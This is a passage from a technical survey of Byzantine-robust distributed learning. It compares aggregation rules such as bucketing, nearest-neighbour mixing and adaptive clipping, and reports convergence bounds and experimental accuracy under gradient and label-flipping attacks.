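| Plain average | δ² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA | δ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.020 | 9 |
| Centred clipping | δ | 0.10 | 0.30 |

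FABA repeatedly discards the message furthest from the average. Peng and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than order δ²ξ² here, so the plain average is optimal up to a constant factor. This agrees with the earlier floor of order δζ², although ξ measures the most unusual honest worker and ζ measures an average one. In the ten-worker example, δ²ξ² is 0.81 and δζ² is 0.90.

These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the robust rules perform worse. Peng and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten workers, one of which had mislabelled data. When each worker held one class, the plain average was the most accurate rule, and the trimmed mean failed for neural networks. When the workers' data were similar, the robust rules did well, and the plain average was clearly worse than they were for the linear classifier. The test with one class per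 worker was hard for every rule, because no honest worker had correct examples of the class held by the worker with mislabelled data.

They also varied the proportion of labels that the worker flipped. With the most uneven data, the average was best at every proportion. With slightly less uneven data, it was best when the worker flipped up to 80 per cent of its labels, but not when it flipped all of them.

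Peng and colleagues recommend averaging when workers' data differ strongly and attackers can only change labels. The limit on attackers is essential because averaging has no protection against altered messages.

### Averaging in random groups

Bucketing, the remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose, makes the messages more alike before the server applies a robust rule:

1. The server shuffles the n messages.
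2. It divides them into groups of s, called buckets.
3. It averages the messages in each bucket.
4. It applies a rule such as the median to these averages.

If the server averages messages in buckets of size s, the expected squared distance between two honest averages is 1/s of that between two honest messages. But one attacker can corrupt the average of its whole bucket. With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, buckets of two give 13 averages, of which up to five, or 38 per cent, are corrupted. Buckets of three give only nine averages, so five corrupted ones would be a majority.

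The table shows accuracy on MNIST with sorted data. The tests without attackers ran longer and used some digits far more often than others, so their results are not directly comparable with those of the tests with attackers.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, buckets of two | Mimic | Mimic, buckets of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
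| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Bucketing helped most with rules that had been ignoring honest workers. Krum still performed poorly under the mimic attack, but the proof for Krum with bucketing requires attackers to be in fewer than a quarter of the buckets, and here they could be in up to 38 per cent.

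The benefit also depends on luck. If four honest workers send −1, −1, 1 and 1, two of the three ways to pair them give averages of 0 and 0. The third gives −1 and 1, which are as far apart as before.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* replaces the random groups with a fixed procedure, nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM):

1. For each message, the server finds the n − f messages nearest to it, counting the message itself.
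2. It replaces the message with their average.
3. It applies a robust rule to the n averages.

In the mimic example, each message of 1 becomes the average of four 1s and two −1s, which is 0.33. Each −1 becomes the average of three −1s and three 1s, which is 0. Mixing therefore lowers the median from 1 to 0.33.

How well mixing works still depends on the size of the false messages. In the earlier example, five honest workers send values from 0.8 to 1.2, and the other two workers are attackers. If both attackers send −10, mixing changes every honest message to 1.0, which moves the median from 0.9 to the correct value of 1.0. If both send 0.65, mixing makes the median slightly worse, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.89.

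The paper proves that mixing changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most

8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1).

With 100 workers, two of them Byzantine, a coefficient of 4 falls to at most 0.82. But the bound is lower than κ only if fewer than one worker in nine is Byzantine. With four Byzantine workers out of 17, as in the main experiment, the bound is more than twice κ, so the proof doesn't explain the good results there.

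That experiment used MNIST and worker momentum with β = 0.9. The researchers drew each worker's share of the digits from a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller α makes the shares more unequal, and set α = 0.1 to make the data very uneven. They ran five attacks: the within-noise shift and the reversed gradient, both with optimised scales, and sign flipping, label flipping and mimic. The table gives each method's accuracy under the attack that hurt it most. Without attackers, training reached 98.0 per cent accuracy.

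| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Each rule's lowest accuracy across the attacks was highest with mixing, but mixing did not give the best result under every attack. Under the within-noise shift, the geometric median reached 92.0 per cent accuracy alone, 81.3 with mixing and 39.8 with bucketing. Bucketing probably did so badly because buckets of two can raise the attackers' share from four in 17 to four in nine, and the within-noise shift gets much stronger as that share approaches one half. Mimic was the mildest attack against mixing, with accuracies of 96 to 98 per cent, unlike in the 2025 tests that chose the target differently.

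On CIFAR-10, two attackers among 17 workers were enough to defeat bucketing. With α = 1, the within-noise shift held the median and the geometric median with bucketing to about 10 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing. With more similar data (α = 10), the median stayed at about 10 per cent and the geometric median barely reached 30 per cent. Mixing was far more accurate at both values of α.

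### A size limit taken from the messages

Many experiments also clip messages before aggregation, shortening any message longer than a fixed limit C. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues prove that this breaks the robustness guarantee for every C. The guarantee limits the error to a constant κ times the spread of the honest messages. Suppose C = 1 and every honest worker sends 5. The honest messages have no spread, so a robust rule must output exactly 5. After clipping, the honest messages are all 1, so the rule outputs 1 and the error is 4.

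Their alternative, adaptive robust clipping (ARC), takes the limit from the messages themselves:

1. The server sorts the messages by length.
2. It calculates k = 2(f/n)(n − f), rounded down.
3. It shortens the k longest messages to the length of the next longest.
4. It passes all the messages to a robust rule, usually after nearest-neighbour mixing.

With one attacker among 11 workers, k is 1, so the server shortens only the longest message. With four attackers among 17 workers, k is 6. If all the honest workers send messages of length 5, the limit can't fall below 5, because more than k workers are honest. The limit also can't exceed the length of the longest honest message, because k is at least f.

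The proof gives a coefficient of at most κ + 2f/(n − 2f), which is never more than 3κ, so the worst-case guarantee still holds but is weaker. The benefit is that the server's output is never longer than the longest honest gradient, which ordinary robust rules don't ensure. Allouah and colleagues show that this can reduce the error below the usual floor if the honest gradients are small at the start and the number of attackers is close to the maximum any method can tolerate. With fewer than 640 workers, however, their theorem covers at most one value of f, so it can't explain most of their experiments.

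Those experiments combined each rule with mixing and again recorded the worst result from five attacks. On MNIST, with ten honest workers and one attacker, ARC made little difference when α was 0.5 or more. It raised accuracy from below 65 per cent to almost 98 at α = 0.1, and from about 15 per cent to more than 85 in the most extreme division of the data.

More attackers reduced the benefit in that extreme case. Accuracy stayed above 85 per cent with two attackers but fell with three, although the trimmed mean still reached about 70 per cent. With milder differences between workers' data (α = 0.5), ARC helped noticeably only when there were many attackers. With seven attackers and ten honest workers, accuracy was above 80 per cent with ARC and below 40 per cent without it.

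A fixed limit, C, was hard to choose. In a system of 15 workers with three attackers, C = 2 worked best at α = 0.1, but C = 20 was much better in the extreme case. With a fourth attacker, accuracy at C = 2 and α = 0.1 dropped below 50 per cent. The same limit protected well against sign flipping, but training collapsed under label flipping. ARC matched or beat the best fixed limit in every configuration.

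On CIFAR-10, with one attacker among 17 workers, the worst-case accuracies were:

| Data | No attackers | Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean with ARC | Geometric median | Geometric median with ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2 | 76.5% | 51.6% | 67.8% | 41.2% | 67.0% |
| α = 0.075 | 70% | 40.7% | 60.5% | 16.0% | 60.0% |

A gap of about ten points remains. ARC limits only the length of messages, so attackers can still send a misleading message that is no longer than an honest one.

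ARC loses its advantage when training starts from a poor point. Allouah and colleagues multiplied the model's initial parameters by factors from 1 to 5, with one attacker and the extreme division of MNIST. At a factor of 1, the normal starting point, ARC improved accuracy by about 70 percentage points. The benefit began to shrink noticeably at a factor of 4, and at 5 accuracy was about 10 per cent with or without ARC. Training without attackers did similarly badly at a factor of 5, so the poor start was enough to prevent learning.

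### Pulling updates towards trusted data

A server with some reliable data of its own can escape the error floor, because it no longer depends entirely on the workers' messages. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, propose such a defence, BR-DRAG. In each round the server trains briefly on a small checked data set, 3,000 examples by default, to obtain a reference update r. It then rescales each worker's update g to the length of r and replaces it with

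(1 − λ) × rescaled g + λ × r, where λ = c × (1 − cosine similarity of g and r).

The constant c sets the strength of the correction. With c = 0.5, an update perpendicular to r becomes an equal mixture of itself and r, and one pointing exactly opposite to r is replaced by r. FLTrust, the earlier defence based on trusted data, would ignore both updates, although the perpendicular one might come from an honest worker with rare data. Because of the rescaling, an attacker also gains nothing by sending a larger update.

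Xiao and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) with 40 workers, ten of which took part in each round. They report that BR-DRAG withstood very uneven data and high proportions of attackers better than FLTrust and the geometric median. Their convergence proof allows any proportion of attackers, but it assumes that honest updates agree with r overall. The values of c it permits also depend on the attackers' share and direction, which the server doesn't know.

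The trusted data also have to cover the unusual workers. In the ten-worker example, a server with examples like worker 1's could use them when it computes r. Without such examples, BR-DRAG would pull worker 1's gradient towards the other workers' gradients, even when worker 1 was honest.

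## Measuring the damage to speed and final accuracy

Proofs and experiments can give very different impressions of the same defence. A proof bounds the damage from any attack that satisfies its assumptions, while an experiment measures what one attack does to one model in a fixed number of rounds.

### What a convergence bound measures

If the loss is bowl-shaped, a proof can bound how far above its minimum the loss ends up, as the lower bound for memoryless rules does. A neural network's loss has many valleys, so most proofs bound the length of the true gradient instead. A gradient of zero means that training has come to rest, though not necessarily at a good model.

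For worker momentum combined with a robust rule, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the squared length of the gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most of order

√(σ²(1/n + δ)/T).

This falls like 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds, and halving the length of the gradient itself takes 16 times as many. The 1/n term reflects the usual benefit of averaging n workers' noise. The δ term is the increase that comes from not knowing which workers are honest.

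A guarantee about the average over all rounds does not cover the last round. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* gives a guarantee of this kind and notes that it applies to a model picked at random from all the rounds. In practice, people keep the last model or the one that tests best.

### The slowdown for 25 workers

If five of 25 workers are Byzantine, then δ = 0.2 and 1/n + δ = 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.24, compared with 0.04 if all 25 workers were honest. To reach the same bound, training needs 0.24/0.04 = 6 times as many rounds T. In general, f Byzantine workers multiply the number of rounds needed by 1 + f.

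Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that SafeguardSGD, which excludes workers whose accumulated gradients stray too far, needs a number of rounds proportional to δ² + 1/n to reach a gradient of a given length. In the example this is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, twice the value without attackers, so training takes twice as many rounds. In general, the attack multiplies the number of rounds by 1 + f²/n.

| Workers n | Byzantine f | Momentum with a robust rule | SafeguardSGD |
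|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 2 | 1.04 |
| 25 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 25 | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| 100 | 20 | 21 | 5 |

These factors leave out constants, which can be very large. The full theorem for momentum has 1 + cf in place of 1 + f, where c is the constant in the rule's robustness guarantee. The proven value of c for centred clipping is 4,000, so two attackers among 25 workers would give a factor of about 8,000 instead of 3. No experiment has shown a slowdown close to that. The formulas help show how the slowdown grows with the number of attackers, but they can't be used to predict how long a run will take.

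SafeguardSGD's factors look much better, but the two proofs are not directly comparable. The momentum result bounds an average over all rounds and assumes only that the noise has bounded variance. The SafeguardSGD result guarantees, with high probability, a short gradient in a constant fraction of the rounds. It omits logarithmic factors and assumes that the noise never exceeds a fixed size. Karimireddy and colleagues object that this assumption excludes even bell-curve noise. Allen-Zhu and colleagues partly answer the objection in a footnote, which states that the results still hold, up to logarithmic factors, if large deviations are about as rare as under a bell curve. The theorem still excludes heavy-tailed noise. This exclusion probably accounts for much of the gap between δ and δ², because honest messages with rare extreme values let an attacker hide a larger error in each round.

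SafeguardSGD is also guaranteed to reach an approximate local minimum, which is a stronger result than reaching a point where the gradient is small. The bound on the number of rounds for this guarantee is larger by a factor of d, the number of parameters.

Neither formula contains the attack scale. The momentum proof uses only the fact that the rule's output stays close to the honest mean whatever the attackers send. The SafeguardSGD proof relies on a limit on the accumulated deviation of any attacker still in training. Both bounds therefore hold even at the most harmful scale, but they don't identify it, and an attack at another scale may do far less damage.

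### When the loss gets steeper

Most of these proofs also assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that a move of length r changes the gradient by at most L·r for some fixed L. Even a simple function such as x⁴ breaks this assumption, because its gradient, 4x³, changes faster and faster as x grows.

The difference matters when an attacker can move the model's parameters. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1. From x = 1, the next step leads to 0.6, which is closer to the minimum at zero. If an attack has pushed x to 3, an honest step leads to −7.8 and the one after that to about 182, so training diverges even if the attack has stopped.

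Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, replace the fixed L with L₀ + L₁ × (length of the gradient), which allows the loss to curve more sharply where the gradient is longer. The workers send momentum to the server, which applies a robust rule, rescales the result to length 1 and multiplies it by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model moves from x = 3 to 2.9.

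They prove that after K rounds, the expected length of the gradient in the best round is at most 4κζ plus a term that shrinks like K^(−1/4). Here κ is a robustness coefficient defined with plain distances instead of squared ones, and ζ measures data heterogeneity. The 4κζ term is the familiar error floor, which vanishes if all workers have the same kind of data. A guarantee for the best round is weaker than one for the average, since the server has no record of which round was best.

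In the MNIST test, three of 20 workers reversed their gradients. Accuracy was about 86 per cent with rescaled steps, 82 per cent with ordinary momentum and the same learning-rate decay, and 77 to 79 per cent with a constant learning rate. When the attackers used wrong labels instead, rescaling made no consistent difference. The main results include no run without attackers, so they do not show how much of rescaling's advantage comes from resisting the attack and how much from faster training in general.

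### What a test score can hide

Accuracy after a fixed number of rounds doesn't show whether an attack only slowed training or limited the accuracy the model can eventually reach. If a model reaches 70 per cent accuracy under attack and 80 per cent without, more training might or might not close the gap.

Measuring the error round by round helps to separate the two. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression*, did this for a simple classifier on simulated data, using the median and the trimmed mean. The error fell steeply at first and then levelled off, and the remaining gap was larger when there were attackers or heavy-tailed noise. Their bound has a matching form. For N examples divided equally among n workers, and ignoring constants and the size of the model, the error is of order

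(1/√N) × (1 + δ√n).

The 1 stands for the error from limited data, and δ√n for the error the attackers add. With 25 workers and δ = 0.2, the attackers double the error. If 100 workers share the same N examples, the attackers triple it, because each worker has less data and its gradient is noisier.

Scores also depend on which checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, researchers test. The 2019 experiments with the within-noise shift reported the best checkpoint's score, which hides any later collapse. A server can choose the best checkpoint only if it has reliable data to test on.

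An attack's name may be a poor guide to its strength. Bolatov and colleagues ran the within-noise shift with z = 1, while *Byzantine-Robust Muon* used z = 0.1 and called it a mild setting. In what Bolatov and colleagues call a mimic attack, the attackers send −2 times the honest mean after 50 honest rounds. This is a reversed-gradient attack with ε = 2 and does not copy an honest worker.

Tuning can also make a method look better than it would in practice. Bolatov and colleagues chose a separate learning rate for each combination of attack, rule and method, but a real operator would have to choose one without knowing which attack was coming.

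### What Muon does to an aggregated gradient

Most of a neural network's parameters are arranged in matrices, and so are their gradients. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon keeps the patterns and sets all the strengths to 1. For example, if a gradient matrix is diagonal with entries 3 and 0.1, Muon's step is diagonal with entries 1 and 1. The exact calculation is slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, called Newton–Schulz iterations.

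Multiplying the whole matrix by 0.6 doesn't change Muon's step, so an attack that only shortens the aggregated gradient does no harm. But Muon can magnify a small error. If an attack changes the 0.1 to −0.1, the step along that pattern changes from 1 to −1.

In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, the server takes this kind of step using robustly aggregated worker momentum. The convergence bound again has an error floor when workers' data differ. With a version of the geometric median and 20 per cent attackers, this floor can be almost 11 times the average distance of the honest workers' gradients from their mean, if that distance does not grow with the gradient. Because this bound is loose, the experiments are more informative.

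### A thirtyfold stronger attack on a language model

One experiment trained a language model with 38 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. It used seven honest workers and two others that were either harmless or Byzantine. The server used the geometric median, and training lasted 1,200 rounds.

The main attack was directional, moving every coordinate against the sign of the honest mean. The shift was s·√h standard deviations of the workers' messages, where s is the attack's strength and h is the number of honest workers. With seven honest workers, the shift is 0.26 standard deviations at s = 0.1, which is well within the noise, and 7.9 at s = 3. A second attack sent −5 times the honest mean.

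The researchers measured perplexity per byte on stories the model had not seen. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely bytes. The table gives averages over five runs. AdamW is a standard optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Normalised SGD rescales the whole step to a fixed length.

| Optimiser | No attack | Directional, 0.1 | Directional, 3 | Reversed, ε = 5 |
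|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 5.038 | 6.676 | 7.034 | 8.035 |
| Normalised SGD | 3.620 | 3.695 | 3.789 | 3.599 |
| AdamW | 2.268 | 2.345 | 2.358 | 2.315 |
| Muon | 1.875 | 1.920 | 1.938 | 1.876 |

Making the directional attack 30 times stronger added little damage. The weak version caused 71 per cent of the strong version's rise in perplexity for Muon and 82 per cent for plain SGD. This is consistent with the geometric median's response curve, which levels off.

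The optimiser made a larger difference than the strength of the attack. Under the strong directional attack, the probability that the model gave to the correct next byte fell on average by about 3 per cent with Muon and 28 per cent with plain SGD. But plain SGD had done badly from the start, and its chosen learning rate was the highest of those tested, so a higher one might have helped. With AdamW the fall was about 4 per cent, too close to Muon's to show that either resists attacks better.

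An earlier version of the experiment stopped after 300 rounds. In that version, the weak directional attack raised Muon's perplexity from 2.55 to 2.99, which is a 15 per cent drop in the probability of the correct byte. In the longer experiment, the same attack lowered that probability by only 2 per cent. The learning rates and the number of honest workers in the attack-free runs also differed, but the comparison suggests that the attack mostly delayed Muon. Plain SGD shows the opposite pattern. Its perplexity after 300 rounds was 11.62 without an attack and 11.69 with one, a small difference because the model had hardly learned anything that an attack could spoil.

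### Average accuracy and the worst class

The image experiments in *Byzantine-Robust Muon* used CIFAR-10, a network with 11 million parameters, and 25 workers with very uneven data. Five workers were Byzantine. The server averaged the messages in random pairs and then took the geometric median. After 500 rounds, the researchers tested the checkpoint that had done best on separate validation images. For Muon, the average accuracy over the ten classes and the accuracy on the worst class were:

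| Attack | Average accuracy | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 72.4% |
| Copying one honest worker | 84.3% | 59.2% |
| Reversed, ε = 0.1 | 83.9% | 57.3% |
| Reversed, ε = 1 | 78.4% | 26.1% |
| Directional, 0.1 | 74.0% | 25.1% |

Raising ε from 0.1 to 1 lowered average accuracy by less than six points but worst-class accuracy by 31. The average alone would not show that the model had become nearly useless for one kind of object. The worst-class figures are unstable, however, with standard deviations across five runs of 24 and 17 points under the last two attacks.

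The comparison also depends on whether losses are counted in percentage points or as a share of the accuracy reached without an attack. The directional attack lowered accuracy by 14 points for Muon and about 15 for plain SGD. But plain SGD reached only 39.8 per cent without an attack, so it lost more than a third of its accuracy, while Muon lost a sixth.

A fairer test of resistance compares optimisers that do about equally well without an attack. On ViT-Tiny, a small image model of another type, Muon reached 66.5 per cent accuracy without an attack and AdamW reached 64.7. The directional attack at strength 3 reduced these to 25.3 and 18.0 per cent, and a reversal with ε = 5 reduced them to 31.7 and 21.5. Muon lost less accuracy under both attacks, though only Muon used worker momentum.

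In contrast to the language model, the image model was very sensitive to the strength of the directional attack. With 20 honest workers, strengths of 0.1, 1 and 3 correspond to shifts of 0.45, 4.5 and 13.4 standard deviations. Muon's accuracy on the larger network was 74.0, 34.8 and 30.4 per cent. Most of the damage came between the first two, and tripling the shift again added little. (The last figure is from the final model instead of the best checkpoint, which exaggerates the difference slightly if anything.)

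The timing of an attack may matter more than its strength. In another test, the workers trained for 500 rounds without an attack and then for 200 rounds under attack. The directional attack at strength 3 lowered the final accuracy from 91.4 to 83.7 per cent, whereas the same attack lowered it by nearly 58 points when it began in the first round. The later phase was also shorter and used a learning rate ten times lower, which gave the attackers less opportunity to change the model.

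### When averaging beats a robust rule

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* also compared aggregation rules, again with messages averaged in pairs first. Muon's accuracy with each was:

| Rule | No attack | Reversed, ε = 0.1 | Reversed, ε = 1 | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 89.2% | 88.8% | 88.3% | 88.2% |
| Geometric median | 88.0% | 83.9% | 78.4% | 84.3% |
| Centred clipping | 76.3% | 81.8% | 69.6% | 73.2% |
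| Median | 70.3% | 60.3% | 28.0% | 64.9% |
| Krum | 54.9% | 22.7% | 25.8% | 46.7% |

The first column shows how much each defence reduces accuracy when nobody attacks. The geometric median reduces it by about one point, but Krum reduces it by 34, which is more than the geometric median lost under the directional attack at strength 0.1. A table that listed only the results under attack would not show this. The runs without an attack divided the data among 25 honest workers, while the attacked runs divided it among 20, so each honest worker had more data under attack. That may be why centred clipping did better with ε = 0.1 than with no attack.

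Averaging matched or beat the geometric median in every column, and also with plain and normalised SGD. The reversed gradients only shorten the average, which by the earlier formula is 0.78 times the honest mean for ε = 0.1 and 0.6 times for ε = 1. Muon's step does not depend on this length, so it is almost the same as without attackers.

The same property makes averaging dangerous once the attack is strong enough. With ε = 5, the average is −0.2 times the honest mean, so plain SGD would take a short step backwards, while Muon takes a full-sized one.

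To test stronger attacks, the researchers let the attacker try four false messages in every round: the directional attack at strengths 1 and 3, a variant of the strength-3 attack in which the copies differed, and a reversal with ε = 5. The attacker saw what the geometric median would output for each and sent the message whose output pointed furthest against the honest mean. Final accuracy with the geometric median fell from 88.1 to 36.5 per cent. With averaging it fell from 88.7 to 10.0 per cent, no better than guessing, although the attacker had chosen its messages to defeat the geometric median. The robust rule was clearly better than averaging here, but it gave little protection, since accuracy still fell by 52 points. An attacker who tried more than four messages could do even more damage.

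### Too much momentum

Worker momentum reduces the noise in which an attacker can hide, so more of it might seem better. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* tested four settings on the image task, with the geometric median and the directional attack at strength 0.1:

| β | No attack | Reversed, ε = 0.1 | Directional, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.5% | 74.9% | 73.4% |
| 0.7 | 88.2% | 85.6% | 82.7% |
| 0.9 | 88.0% | 83.3% | 74.0% |
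| 0.97 | 78.3% | 63.9% | 51.0% |

Accuracy was highest at β = 0.7, with or without an attack. With β = 0.97, a worker's message is about as smooth as a plain average of its gradients over 66 rounds, or about 13% of a 500-round run. Many of those gradients were computed when the model was quite different. The 2021 experiments in which β = 0.99 worked well lasted roughly 6,000 rounds, so the averaged gradients spanned a smaller share of training.

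The directional attack lowered accuracy by only two points without momentum, but by 14 points at β = 0.9 and 27 at β = 0.97, possibly because it follows the sign of the honest mean. Without momentum, noise flips many of these signs from round to round, so the attack's pushes partly cancel. Momentum makes the signs change slowly, so the pushes add up. Very uneven data would make this worse, since momentum does not smooth out the differences between workers' data.

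Bolatov and colleagues got a different result on MNIST, where values of β from 0.9 to 0.99 did better than any lower value when attackers reversed their own gradients. The best amount of momentum evidently depends on the attack and the task as well as the length of the run.

### Small models and few attack sizes

The largest language model in these 2026 experiments has 38 million parameters, and the model in *Covenant-72B* is about 1,900 times as large. Bolatov and colleagues also trained a character-level language model with 0.4 million parameters on Shakespeare's works. With rescaled steps, its final perplexity was between 10.1 and 10.7 under all the attacks, usually the lowest among the three methods they compared.

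Wang and colleagues used an even smaller model, with about 250 coefficients, to predict the outcomes of Connect-4 games. When two of ten workers were Byzantine, the plain average reached 26.8 per cent accuracy, while the median and the trimmed mean each reached 75.1 per cent. Training on one worker's data alone gave 66.8 per cent, so collaboration improved accuracy only with a robust rule. Their attacks were large and had fixed sizes, such as multiplying a worker's gradient by −5. Bolatov and colleagues did not vary the scale of their attacks either, so *Byzantine-Robust Muon* is the only one of the three studies that did.

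Model size has two opposing effects, described earlier, so its overall effect on the results is hard to predict. Honest gradients can become more alike in a larger model, but an attacker also has more coordinates to choose from.

### Errors on new data

An attack can also harm generalisation, the model's ability to handle examples not in the training data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) compares Byzantine workers with workers that can only poison their data. A poisoning worker follows the training procedure, but on false data that it must choose before training starts.

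In earlier proofs, the two kinds of attacker had similar power over the training loss. Boudou and colleagues instead study stability, measured by how much the trained model's loss on any example can change when one example in one honest worker's data set is changed. A stable method can't depend too heavily on particular examples, so its model should do about as well on new data as on its training data.

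The robust rule SMEA finds the n − f messages that vary least in their most variable direction and averages them, where n is the number of workers and f is the number of dishonest ones. Under SMEA with convex losses, poisoning adds instability of order f/(n − f). Byzantine workers can add at least order √(f/(n − 2f)) if they make up a third or more of the group. With 15 workers, five of them dishonest, these expressions are 0.5 and 1. With seven dishonest workers, they are 0.88 and 2.6.

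The proof's construction shows why sending arbitrary messages helps the attackers. Suppose that five honest workers send 1, five send −1, and five Byzantine workers all send 2. The ten values with the least variance are the 2s and the 1s, so the rule outputs their mean, 1.5, although the honest mean is 0. The size of the false value matters here, as it does for Multi-Krum. A value just below 3 would move the output to almost 2, but above 3 the honest messages have the least variance, so the rule selects them.

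The attackers can also react to the values that honest workers send. If changing one example makes an honest worker send 0 instead of 1, the attackers switch to an enormous value. The rule then excludes them and outputs −0.1, the new honest mean. Changing one example has therefore turned a step of 1.5 into a small step in the opposite direction, and this repeats in every round. Poisoning workers could not do this, because they cannot change their data during training.

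Boudou and colleagues simulated this construction with 15 workers, between one and seven of them dishonest, a single parameter and five passes through the data. Byzantine workers caused a larger generalisation error than the worst poisoning attack in every case, including those with fewer than a third dishonest, where no one has proved that the errors differ in order of magnitude. They chose the data and the loss to be as unfavourable as possible, so the size of the gap in ordinary training remains unknown.

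If each worker had to prove cryptographically that it computed its update from data it had committed to in advance, a Byzantine worker could in effect do no more than poison its data. Boudou and colleagues recommend combining such proofs with a robust rule, since the committed data could still be false.
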